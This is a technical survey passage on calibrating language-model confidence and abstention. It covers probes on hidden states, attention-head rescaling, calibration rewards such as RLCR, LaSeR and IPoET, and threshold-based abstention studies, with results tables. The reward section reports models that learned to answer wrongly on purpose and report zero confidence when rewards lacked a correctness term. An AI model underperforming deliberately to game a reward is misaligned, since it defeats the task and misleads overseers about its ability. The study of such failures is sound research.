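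A linear probe reads the activations at one of these tokens in a middle layer, and estimates the chance that a confident answer is wrong. In the next four layers, the method rescales the output z of each attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier positions:

z′ = (1 + (g − 1)s) z

Here g is a learned number for that head, and s is the probe's estimate, or 0 if that estimate is below 50%. If s is 0, the head works normally. If s is 0.8 and g is 0, the head's output shrinks to a fifth of its normal size.

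Training adjusts only the values of g, 128 in Qwen and 32 in Gemma, and leaves the model's own weights fixed. The loss penalises wrong answers that still lean towards "yes" and right answers that lose more than 30% of their lean towards "yes". It also keeps each g near 1 unless changing it helps.

| Model and place of intervention | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers moved from "yes" to "no" | Right answers moved from "yes" to "no" |
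|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 21.9% | 0.665 | – | – |
| Qwen, last token before the report | 11.7% | 0.903 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen, the five tokens before that | 9.2% | 0.911 | 63.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemma, none | 26.3% | 0.768 | – | – |
| Gemma, last token before the report | 16.9% | 0.817 | 52.5% | 11.6% |
| Gemma, the five tokens before that | 23.6% | 0.821 | 9.5% | 0.7% |

The rise in Qwen's AUROC matters more than the fall in ECE because it means the reports separate right answers from wrong ones much better. Suppose Qwen says "yes" to 1,000 answers, of which 750 are right. After the intervention at the last token, about 669 right answers and 45 wrong ones would keep their "yes". An operator who showed only those answers would raise accuracy from 75% to 94%, with 71% coverage.

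The improvement comes from information already in the model, since nothing before the probe's layer changes. But the probe was trained on correctness labels, and the intervention passes on its predictions. Judging how much the model itself contributes would require comparing the 0.903 with the probe's own AUROC on the same questions, and the paper reports the probe's AUROC only on its training data.

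The experiment also tested the intervention at the first token after the answer, which is close to the post-answer state. There, it changed only 0.1% of Qwen's unjustified "yes" reports. The researchers then stopped the later layers at all six tokens from attending to the reasoning and the answer. The same intervention then changed 70.2% of the reports, while the restriction alone changed 1.0%. Normally, the later tokens seem to attend to the reasoning and the answer again and override what the first token passes on, so improving the post-answer state could have little effect on the reported confidence. The parallel is imperfect because the prompt had already told the model to report its confidence, and the intervention left the early and middle layers at that token unchanged.

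### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so it could in principle change the post-answer state as well as the reported confidence. According to Tan and colleagues, Damani and colleagues were the first to use it successfully to train reasoning and calibration together. The RLCR reward they used is z − (c − z)², where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and c is the reported confidence.

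In each training step the model writes several responses to the same question, each with an answer and a confidence. A grader marks the answers, the formula scores each response, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average. For four responses, the numbers might look like this:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward | Reward minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 0.99 | +0.76 |
| Right | 60% | 0.84 | +0.61 |
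| Wrong | 90% | −0.81 | −1.04 |
| Wrong | 30% | −0.09 | −0.32 |

The update makes the responses with positive values more likely and the others less likely, with the largest decrease for the confidently wrong response. The cautious wrong response also becomes less likely, because missing the point for correctness outweighs the benefit of its lower confidence. The effect on confidence is clearest when every response is wrong. If the group held only the two wrong responses, the average would be −0.45, and the one with 30% confidence would become more likely.

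Over many questions the two incentives combine neatly. An answer with a chance p of being right earns, on average,

p² − (c − p)²

The first term grows when the model picks a better answer, so training rewards effort as well as honest confidence.

Tan and colleagues tested this and other rewards in July 2026. The table shows the trained Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on easy problems from the mathematics dataset DeepMath and on a version of the reading test HotpotQA with two source texts removed from each question.

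| Reward | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and squared error | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice the squared error | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| A hybrid of squared and logarithmic scores | 33.1% | 61.1% | 19.2% |

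When the reward included no point for correctness, the model learned to fail and report zero confidence. When the squared error counted double, failing on purpose gave a higher expected reward only on questions with less than a 50% chance of success, and the model lost proportionally more accuracy on hard questions than on easy ones. This incentive did not always lead to deliberate failure, since the same reward left accuracy almost unchanged at 32% on the hard problems of another mathematics set, BigMath.

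The hybrid in the last row satisfies the paper's mathematical conditions for a safe reward but still lowered accuracy on DeepMath by 20 points. Proving that a reward gives no incentive to fail therefore doesn't guarantee that training will go well. Among the safe rewards, the balance between over- and underconfidence mostly followed the theory. Models trained for correctness alone were the most overconfident, and those trained with the single squared-error term were well calibrated on BigMath.

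Other researchers have moved away from proper scoring rules. Tan and colleagues mention a reward from Ma and colleagues based on the absolute gap between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. Another, from Luo and colleagues, targets the error rate across all levels of coverage and so emphasizes ranking. This addresses the weakness that Wang and colleagues found in RLCR, which improved calibration but not ranking. Tan and colleagues list only measures of answers and stated confidence, so their comparison cannot show whether any reward changed the model's underlying confidence state.

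### Looking inside a model trained with this reward

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined the model's internals as well as its reported confidence in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. They rewarded a right answer with 2c − c² points and a wrong one with −c², where c is the model's stated confidence. This is equivalent to the RLCR reward. After training, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

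The trained model's average confidence shifted, and its confidence also helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.166, whereas a model that stated 36% for every answer would score about 0.23. Supervised fine-tuning on confidence targets also reduced overconfidence in the same comparison, but it lowered the share of exactly matching answers from 24.5% to between 21.1% and 22.4%, while training with the reward raised it to 27.4%.

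To find out what had changed, Guo and colleagues compared the model before and after training in several ways:

- They applied the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers at the confidence token, to see which rating each layer favoured. Before training, right and wrong answers both ended up favouring high ratings. After it, the late layers moved many wrong answers towards low ones.
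- They projected the last layer's activations at that token onto the directions of greatest variation. After training, the states lay in a smoother order from low to high confidence.
- They measured how much the model's next-token probabilities had changed at each position. Almost all of the change was at the digit of the confidence rating, with little in the reasoning or the surrounding format.
- They compared the overall arrangement of the activations with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two sets of states have the same geometry. It stayed close to 1 in every layer.

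They conclude that training sharpened a confidence signal the model already had. The readout diagnosis predicts this pattern, but the measurements are weak evidence about the post-answer state because the CKA scores come from the tokens that express confidence, not from the first token after the answer.

CKA can also miss changes in small components. Suppose 90% of the variance in the activations lies along one direction and 10% along another. If training replaced everything along the second direction with unrelated values, linear CKA would still be about 0.99. A correctness signal could easily account for less than 10% of the variance.

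After an answer in a fixed format, the next-token probabilities would barely change even if the model's internal state had changed a great deal. The next token is part of the format, so the model predicts it with near certainty both before and after training. A direct test would train a correctness probe on the state at that position in each version of the model and compare the probes' AUROCs on new questions.

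CKA did detect a change in a second experiment. Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a marker for uncertainty during its reasoning, and penalized errors more heavily when the marker was missing. The late layers diverged steadily from those of the original model. Training can reshape internal states when the task requires a new kind of signal, though learning to report better confidence scores apparently required less internal change.

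### Teaching a model from repeated answers

Supervised fine-tuning needs a target confidence for each example. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and set the target by the number of correct answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then used LoRA to train the model to give its most common answer to each question with that confidence.

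The method teaches the model its success rate on each question, so it needs an answer key. Despite the paper's title, these targets do not measure consistency alone. A model that repeats the same wrong answer ten times is perfectly consistent, but its target is 5%.

Cacioli registered the plan in advance, and it failed. The plan kept only the 1,107 questions on which Gemma's most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. But Gemma usually got a question right either every time or never, so nearly all the remaining confidence targets were 95%. The model could therefore do well in training by always reporting high confidence. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of Gemma's confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the model's accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

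Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, including the 893 whose most common answer was wrong. The AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from the targets and not from practice with the format. This second result is exploratory and comes from one model and one training run.

The trained model's confidence was almost always either 5% or 95%. Withholding every answer marked 5% would have caught 77% of the wrong answers and 22% of the right ones, which is a useful filter. But an operator couldn't usefully adjust the threshold, because the model reported almost no values in between. Accuracy also fell to 49.7%. The first version, trained without wrong answers, had lost almost exactly as much accuracy, so training on wrong answers does not seem to have caused the drop.

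Before training, Cacioli fitted probes to Gemma's activations. The best probe, at the answer's last token in a middle layer, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.837. Even after training, the model's reported confidence reached only 0.774. Cacioli did not repeat the probes afterward, so the study doesn't show whether training improved the confidence state or taught the model to use more of the information already there.

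### Which diagnosis fits better

If the problem is in the readout, a probe on the unchanged model should predict correctness much better than the reported confidence does, and a repair that changes only the computation after the confidence state should close most of that gap. If the state itself lacks information about correctness, the probe should also predict poorly, and no repair to the readout could supply that information.

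On trivia and mathematics, the evidence suggests that the weakness is in how models turn their activations into reported confidence. Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while confidence read from its activations reached 0.837. Qwen3-4B's reported confidence improved from 0.665 to 0.903, although the activations that the probe read did not change.

On SimpleQA, a better readout could raise Gemma 4's phrase ratings from near chance to the 0.66 that a probe on the post-answer state reached, but that would still be a weak signal. Training the state could improve on this only if the model has more information about correctness somewhere else. Its log-probability confidence did no better than the probe, which gives no sign of such information, so the limit on these questions may be what the model knows.

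The two diagnoses are also compatible, because a state can contain both a correctness signal and a stronger commitment signal, and the readout can rely on the commitment signal. The control experiment by Zhao and colleagues is consistent with this, since the components that inflate ratings responded to the model's own answer rather than to the truth. If so, the quickest way to improve the reports is to change which signal the readout uses.

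Repairing the readout would not necessarily change when the model abstains, since the model could report 10% confidence in an answer and still show it. A better report is enough for an operator who withholds answers by an external rule. Kumaran's proposal still has an advantage in principle for the model's own decisions, because changing a state that both the report and the decision use could improve both. These studies scored the reports or used them to trigger a search for evidence, but did not test whether the model's own choice to show or withhold an answer also changed.

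## Training objectives applied to the hidden state

To change the post-answer state, training has to change the weights that produce it. Each training step computes a gradient, which shows how a small change in each trainable parameter would raise or lower the loss. The designer decides how far back the gradient goes. Training improves only the probe unless the gradient continues into the model, where it can change the activations that the probe reads. Most methods that apply a correctness loss to hidden states do not update the model that gives the answers.

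### Probes on an unchanged model

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained only probes. The aim was to predict how reliable an answer would be before the model had written it, which saves the cost of generating an answer just to assess it. The method has four steps:

1. A prompt asks the model how likely it is to solve a problem, and Kale records the activations at the prompt's last token.
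2. The model answers. A new prompt asks how likely the answer is to be right, and Kale records the activations at the end of that prompt too.
3. A "teacher" probe learns to predict correctness from the later activations.
4. A "student" probe learns to predict the teacher's estimate from the earlier activations, by minimising the squared difference between the two.

Kale tested this on five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The table compares the student's average AUROC with that of a probe trained to predict correctness labels directly from the same early activations.

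| Questions | Direct probe, before answering | Student, before answering | Teacher, after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The student probably does better because its targets are less noisy. If 60% of the answers to some kind of question are right, each answer's label is still 0 or 1, but a good teacher's estimate will be near 0.6 for every answer. Graded targets might help in the same way when training a model's state.

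Kale also describes the method as sample-efficient, since a student trained on 25 examples had a lower calibration error than a direct probe trained on 25. But the teacher had already learned from the full training set, so the student benefited indirectly from far more than 25 labels. Students trained in one domain, such as factual questions, gave no consistent benefit in another, such as mathematics. Training a model's state to track correctness might also produce a signal that works only on the kind of question used in training.

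Kale left the model unchanged and leaves end-to-end training to future work. The teacher also used a later state than the post-answer state, taken after the model had processed the request for confidence.

Some methods require no training. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief* (Xiao, Dou et al., 2025) averaged the confidence ratings read from several of a model's last layers. On TriviaQA, this gave Llama 3 8B an ECE of 1.7%, compared with 15.5% for the best alternative tested, but AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.615 against 0.606.

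A probe's score may also depend on information already available in the text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) checked this for written reasoning, using a small network that reads a model's activations step by step. Adding the network's score to a text-based predictor raised the AUROC for detecting failures by only 0.034 to 0.041. A study of a trained confidence state would need a similar text-only comparison to show what the state adds.

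### Pushing right and wrong answers apart

A contrastive loss is another way to separate right answers from wrong ones. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *InternalInspector I²*, fed activations from every layer of Llama 2 7B, taken at the last token of the input, into a separate encoder. The encoder turns each set of activations into a shorter list of numbers e, and training minimises

loss = −log [ exp(e · e⁺ / τ) / Σ exp(e · e⁻ / τ) ]

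Here e⁺ comes from another answer with the same label, each e⁻ comes from an answer with the opposite label, and τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences. The loss falls when answers with the same label have similar encodings and answers with opposite labels have different ones. A classifier trained at the same time turns the encoding into a confidence score. Beigi and colleagues report improvements of up to 20.4% in telling right answers from wrong ones and up to 8.9% in ECE. The gradient stopped at the encoder, so training did not change Llama.

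Applying the contrastive loss directly to the model's state could harm abstention. When the model cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the loss would still pull their nearly identical states towards opposite groups. A proper scoring rule would instead make those states settle at a point that represents the share of right answers.

### A separate judge whose score becomes a reward

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, trained a whole second model to judge answers. This estimator reads the question and the response, and a linear layer converts its hidden state h at the last token into a score between 0 and 1:

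s = w · h + b, cut off at 0 and 1

Training minimises (s − z)², where s is the estimator's output and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gradient reaches all the estimator's weights, so training can change its hidden state at the end of an answer. However, the estimator only judges answers, so this is not the hidden state of a model that generates them.

The estimator ranked answers much better than the answering model's own reports did. In HotpotQA tests with Qwen3-8B-Base, confidence stated after ordinary reinforcement learning had an AUROC of 0.523. Training with RLCR, which rewards accurate stated confidence, gave 0.596. The estimator reached 0.757 on answers from the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work to justify using a whole model rather than a small probe, but their main comparison includes no probe on unchanged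 activations, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from reshaping the hidden state.

With longer training, the estimator's squared error on the training data kept falling, but its Brier score on other domains worsened from a minimum of 0.184 to 0.258. Training the post-answer state could overfit in the same way, so researchers would need to test it on other domains throughout training.

Xu and colleagues then used the estimator to train the answering model. They froze the estimator and gave the answering model the reward

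R = z − (s − z)²

plus a reward for the correct format. This is the RLCR reward with the estimator's score in place of the stated confidence. The answering model can earn more by answering correctly, and also by writing reasoning that makes its correctness easier to judge. They next froze the answering model and updated the estimator on its new responses. The full method, called IPoET, alternates between these stages.

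On HotpotQA, this raised the estimator's AUROC from 0.757 to 0.800 and the answering model's accuracy from 62.2% to 63.3%, although ECE rose from 0.087 to 0.107. After training on mathematics, accuracy was almost unchanged on mathematics, at 74.2%, but fell from 52.9% to 50.9% on other kinds of test.

Updating both models at the same time worked less well. HotpotQA accuracy fell to 60.5%, and average accuracy on tests from other domains fell from 62.3% to 58.4%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the answering model was learning from an estimator that had not yet adapted to its changing responses. Training a state and its probe together in a single model could cause a similar problem.

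The study doesn't show whether the reward changed the answering model's internal states. The scores came from the estimator's activations, so clearer written reasoning could have improved them even if the answering model's own assessment stayed the same.

### Training the model through its confidence rating

Researchers can also train a model to judge its own answers. In the untrained version of this approach, which Xu and colleagues attribute to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), researchers ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability of a positive reply as its confidence. This method had an AUROC of only 0.543 in the HotpotQA test. Terven and colleagues found that training a copy of Qwen3-14B to judge answers helped.

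*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) added LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights, to all the model's linear layers. The model rates an answer from 0 to 9, and the method averages the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives 8 a probability of 70% and 5 a probability of 30%, the average is 7.1, or about 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training applies the logarithmic score to this rescaled average.

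The adapters were meant to keep working on later versions of the model. Early experiments showed that this depended on reading confidence through the model's existing output layer instead of a separate confidence head. One possible reason is that later training can change the direction a separate head learns, while each new version of the model has an output layer that fits its own activations.

The loss applies at the token where the model gives its rating, which comes after the post-answer state. Its gradient flows back through attention to earlier positions, so training can change the post-answer state, but as with RLCR, it may change only the later steps. If a developer enabled the adapter only for the rating, the state formed while the model was answering would stay the same.

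### LaSeR

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Renmin University of China and Tencent developed LaSeR, the closest working method to Kumaran's proposal. LaSeR jointly trains a model to solve problems and to produce a correctness score at the end of each solution. The score is meant to let the model check its own work when no reference answer is available, without writing a separate verification.

The derivation treats verification as a reinforcement learning problem. After a solution, the model would output one of two special tokens, one meaning "right" and the other "wrong", and receive a reward r of 1 if the verdict was correct and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model. The best probabilities for this objective are

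π(token) = π_ref(token) · exp(r / β) / Z

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r = β log [π(token) / π_ref(token)] + β log Z

Yang and colleagues chose a special token that the reference model almost never produces. For Qwen2.5-7B, its probability is about e^(−23). With β = 0.1, a correct verdict multiplies this by e^10, which still leaves only about two in a million. Z is therefore very close to 1, and the last term disappears. The reward for the "right" token is 1 after a right solution and 0 after a wrong one, so it equals z. Since the reference model's log-probability hardly varies, the method treats it as a constant and defines the score

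s = 0.1 × (log π("right" token) + 23)

The target score is 1 for a right solution, which corresponds to a token probability of about one in 440,000, and 0 for a wrong one, which corresponds to about one in 10 billion. The token's probability can therefore encode the model's assessment while staying so low that the model is unlikely to write the token.

The approximation Z ≈ 1 depends on a rare token. Yang and colleagues report only that ordinary words such as "Yes" have reference probabilities below e^(−9). A probability near that limit, multiplied by e^10, would be about 2.7, which is too large to treat Z as 1. The training doesn't depend on the derivation, because minimizing squared error can make any adjustable score track correctness.

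**The training loop.** Each step works as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems.
2. A rule-based checker compares the final answers with the reference answers.
3. Reinforcement learning makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely.
4. The method adds the loss (s − z)², with a weight of 0.1, and weights the examples so that right and wrong solutions count equally overall.
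5. After a warm-up period, the model's own score also contributes a tenth of the signal that decides which solutions become more likely.

The main experiments used OctoThinker-3B (based on Llama), Qwen2.5-7B, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B (a version of Qwen2.5-7B already trained with reinforcement learning). Verification quality is the harmonic mean of the share of right solutions judged right and the share of wrong solutions judged wrong. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests, or three for OctoThinker.

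| Model and training | Accuracy | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker, reinforcement learning only | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| OctoThinker, score trained but not used as a reward | 32.4% | 72.4% |
| OctoThinker, full LaSeR | 32.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning only | 41.8% | 49.2% |
| Qwen, score trained but not used as a reward | 41.1% | 79.9% |
| Qwen, full LaSeR | 42.7% | 79.6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 45.0% | 38.8% |
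| Open-Reasoner-Zero, score trained but not used as a reward | 45.4% | 76.7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, full LaSeR | 45.5% | 77.6% |

The middle row for each model is the most relevant to Kumaran's proposal because it shows the effect of the correctness loss alone. Verification improved greatly in all three models, while accuracy rose in two and fell slightly in one. A correctness loss at the end of a response can therefore improve verification without making answers much less accurate, at least in mathematics.

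The improvement in verification is harder to attribute to a better internal state. The models trained only with reinforcement learning gave written verdicts when prompted, while LaSeR used its trained score. A probe on those models' activations might also have done much better than their verdicts. Without that comparison, the results don't show how much correctness information LaSeR's training added.

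The trained score compared well with external judges. On the trained Qwen model's solutions, it reached 79.6%, compared with 77.4% for the better of two judges of similar size and 80.0% for a judge with 72 billion parameters. It was less reliable outside mathematics. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on general reasoning questions, verification reached only 65–70% during training. The scores of right and wrong solutions overlapped on MMLU-Pro, and overlapped more on GPQA-Diamond, a harder science test. They suggest this happened because the model was weaker at these questions and the 1.5-billion-parameter model used to grade its answers made mistakes.

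A larger weight on the correctness loss reduced the model's reasoning performance. Ordinary supervised training of the verdict token also did, which pushes the token's probability toward 1 after a correct solution and so competes with the model's normal output.

### What LaSeR leaves open

LaSeR trains the score at the end-of-sequence token. If the response ends with the answer, this token comes immediately after the answer, so its position can match that of the post-answer state.

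LaSeR computes its score from the last layer's output, whereas steering the post-answer state in Gemma 3 27B had the strongest effect on reported confidence at layers 21 to 25 of 62. The difference matters because later tokens can't use the last layer's output at earlier positions. Attention at each layer draws on what the layer below produced at those positions, and the model uses the last layer's output only to predict the next token.

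The gradient from LaSeR's loss also passes through the middle layers and may improve the information there. But training could reduce the loss by changing only the last few layers. The model would then draw on the same information as before when later prompted for its confidence, so its reported confidence and its decisions to abstain might not improve. The trained models are public, so researchers could test this by fitting correctness probes to the middle layers before and after training, and by prompting both versions for their confidence.

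Yang and colleagues used the score to judge solutions and to weight them in a vote, but did not use it to test whether the model would withhold an answer. An operator could still use it to show only the solutions the model judged right. If the trained Qwen model judged right and wrong solutions equally accurately, this would raise accuracy from 43% to about 74%, with 46% of solutions shown.

An operator would need to rescale the score before applying a threshold based on how harmful errors are. Giving right and wrong solutions equal total weight changes the score that minimises the loss. If 80% of all solutions are right, the loss-minimising score for a group that is also 80% right is 0.5, not 0.8. A cut-off at 0.5 would then withhold solutions that are less reliable than average, even if most of them are right.

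### An illustrative objective for the proposal

Kumaran's proposal needs a correctness loss on a state that later tokens can use, together with training that makes the model's report and decision depend on it. No direct test appears to have been published by early October 2026. The objective below is an illustration, not a published method. For each answer, it uses these quantities:

- z is the answer's correctness label.
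- s = σ(v · h + b) is the correctness estimate that a probe reads from the post-answer state h in a middle layer.
- c is the confidence the model later reports, from 0 to 1.
- a is the probability that the model chooses to show the answer.
- C is the average of a over a batch of answers, and C₀ is a minimum level of coverage.

The total loss is

task loss + λ₁ (s − z)² + λ₂ [(c − s*)² + (a − g)²] + λ₃ max(0, C₀ − C)²

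The three λ values set the strength of each term. The value s* equals s, but the middle term treats it as a fixed target. The target for the decision is a smooth version of Chow's rule:

g = σ((s* − t) / 0.05), where t = k / (1 + k)

The penalty for a wrong answer is k. g is close to 1 when the estimate is well above the threshold t and close to 0 when the estimate is well below t.

Suppose the model wrongly answers the award question with Kazuo Tanaka, and k is 3, so the threshold is 75%. The table shows the losses before and after training corrects the state, assuming the report and decision have not yet changed.

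| | State not yet corrected | State corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness estimate s | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Reported confidence c | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability of showing the answer a | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Loss on the state, (s − z)² | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Loss on the report, (c − s*)² | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Loss on the decision, (a − g)² | 0.03 | 0.81 |

At first, most of the loss comes from the state. Once the estimate has fallen, most of the loss comes from the report and the decision, and training then lowers them too. Real training would change all three together, but a warm-up period like LaSeR's could improve the state before training ties behaviour to it.

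The task loss preserves the model's ability to answer questions, for example by rewarding correct answers. If its weight is too small, the other terms could reduce accuracy, as a heavily weighted correctness loss did in LaSeR. Applying the correctness term as a loss on answers the model has already written changes the confidence estimate without giving the model a direct incentive to answer wrongly, but using it as a reward could bring back the incentive to fail on purpose.

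The correctness term trains the state to hold a probability, but when s comes from a sigmoid, squared error gives very confident errors little correction. The gradient with respect to v · h is 2(s − z)s(1 − s), which for a wrong answer is 0.29 when s is 0.6 but only 0.02 when s is 0.99. The logarithmic score gives gradients of 0.6 and 0.99 in the same cases. It would correct confident errors faster, but a few mislabelled answers could also have a large influence.

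The proposed training could also make the probe's score unreliable, because it has to change layers before the one the probe reads. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their intervention on attention heads by changing only later layers. If the probe stays fixed during training, the model might learn to lower the loss without representing correctness any better. If the probe trains together with the model, the loss can fall because the probe has improved, even if the state has not. Alternating between training the probe and training the model, as in IPoET, may make training more stable, but checking whether the state had improved would still require fitting new probes to the original and trained models.

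The loss term for the report and decision has to treat the confidence state s as a fixed target, so that training moves behaviour towards the state. Otherwise, the model could reduce the loss by making s follow its existing decisions. This might be easy, since the post-answer state in Gemma 4 already predicts those decisions much better than it predicts correctness.

Even with a fixed target, the model could match s without using the post-answer state, by evaluating the answer again when someone asks for its confidence. One possible remedy is to replace the state with one from another answer during some training steps, and require the report and decision to follow the replacement's estimate. The model could not meet this requirement by evaluating the original answer again. However, it might learn to ignore useful evidence elsewhere in the text.

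Tying the decision to a single estimate could also discard information the model already uses. In their abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues found that in all four models, verbal confidence and log-probability confidence each helped predict abstention after accounting for the other. Kumaran later measured each signal's separate contribution in the models that answered without reasoning. The strongest verbal measure alone contributed a median of 34% of what the confidence signals could explain about abstention, and log-probability confidence alone contributed 11%. If s misses evidence about correctness that the log-probabilities contain, forcing the decision to follow s could make abstention worse.

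The coverage term discourages the model from withholding almost every answer to avoid errors, but a fixed minimum can conflict with the best policy. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the best policy at k = 3 shows only the 500 safest answers and scores 300. A minimum coverage of 70%, if strictly enforced, would force the model to show 200 more answers, each with a 40% chance of being right, and the score would fall to 20. At k = 0.25, the best policy shows 800 answers, so the same minimum would have no effect. A developer would have to vary the minimum with the penalty, or set it low enough that it takes effect only when the model has nearly stopped answering.

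## Training a model when to abstain

Some models already abstain selectively without special training, and studies of abstention training show several ways to lose that ability.

### Abstention without extra training

In a four-phase study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran and colleagues measured how models abstain without being trained to do so. The main results come from GPT-4o on 1,000 multiple-choice SimpleQA questions, except in the steering phase, which used Gemma 3 27B because its activations are accessible.

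In Phase 1, the model answered without an option to abstain, and the researchers recorded its log-probability and verbal confidence. Phase 2 repeated the questions with abstention as a fifth option, and GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time. The researchers then fitted

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ · confidence + β₂ · difficulty)

Confidence was measured from log-probabilities in Phase 1, so the option to abstain could not have influenced it. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, its implicit threshold. The threshold was soft, since ten more points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by only about 12 points. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or how easily a search found relevant text.

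Confidence was the best predictor tested, but it left most of the variation in abstention unexplained (a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 is a perfect fit). Abstaining raised accuracy only a little, from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on those GPT-4o answered. If it would have given the same answers in both phases, GPT-4o withheld about 63% of the wrong ones and 53% of the right ones. It was more selective in Kumaran's later two-phase test, where it saw its finished answer before deciding whether to abstain, though the tests differed in other ways.

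In Phase 3, Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. As the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on those questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Steering therefore changed how often Gemma answered much more than how reliable its answers were.

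Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the decision rule. This division is hard to interpret because the steering direction may partly represent answering versus abstaining. They built it from trials with a large or small gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstention option. Their measure of the confidence shift also includes the probability of the abstention option. Since Gemma always chooses its most probable option, this measure nearly restates the decision it is supposed to explain.

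In Phase 4, the prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold T, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as T rose, but it did not apply the stated rule. The fitted threshold at which it abstained half the time was

T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

At 80% confidence this gives about 46%, although a model following the instruction would answer at any threshold below 80%.

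Gemma rarely abstained under GPT-4o's prompt, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. They also excluded Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4% of questions in Phase 2. All four models they analysed showed the same pattern, but the analysis included only models and prompts that produced enough abstention to study.

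The researchers also tested whether Gemma's abstention depended on information about correctness that its confidence didn't capture. A probe on its activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for log-probability confidence. After they accounted for both confidence measures, the remaining correctness signal predicted abstention no better than chance (0.51). Training therefore has to preserve the link between confidence and abstention, since the test found no sign that a separate correctness signal drives Gemma's abstention. But the probe found little information about correctness, so the result doesn't show that a better signal would have no effect on abstention.

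### Reinforcement learning compared with a separate selector

A developer can teach the answering model to abstain, or leave it unchanged and filter its answers. Terven and colleagues tried both with Qwen3-14B. To filter answers, they used a selector, which is the separate copy of the model that they trained to judge answers. To teach abstention, they used reinforcement learning to train the model to reply with either a short answer or "IDK". The prompt stated a threshold τ, and the scoring rule was the same as before: 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

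They tested four versions of the reinforcement learning, varying how many responses the algorithm compared at once, whether each question appeared with one threshold or three, and whether the reward used the stated threshold or a fixed 75%. They ran each version and the selector with three random seeds. Training used thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, and the main tests used 65% and 85%. The table averages results over the two test thresholds.

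| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA errors among answers | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open errors among answers | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learned version | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Original model's own judgement, calibrated, as a filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
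| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

Reinforcement learning did teach the model to abstain selectively, roughly halving its error rate on TriviaQA. But the model hardly adjusted to the threshold. Terven and colleagues also tested 200 TriviaQA questions at several thresholds:

| Stated threshold | Coverage, best reinforcement-learned version | Errors | Coverage, selector | Errors |
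|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29.8% | 26.8% | 45.7% | 16.1% |
| 75% | 30.3% | 27.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% |
| 90% | 26.5% | 23.9% | 10.3% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 24.5% | 24.5% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

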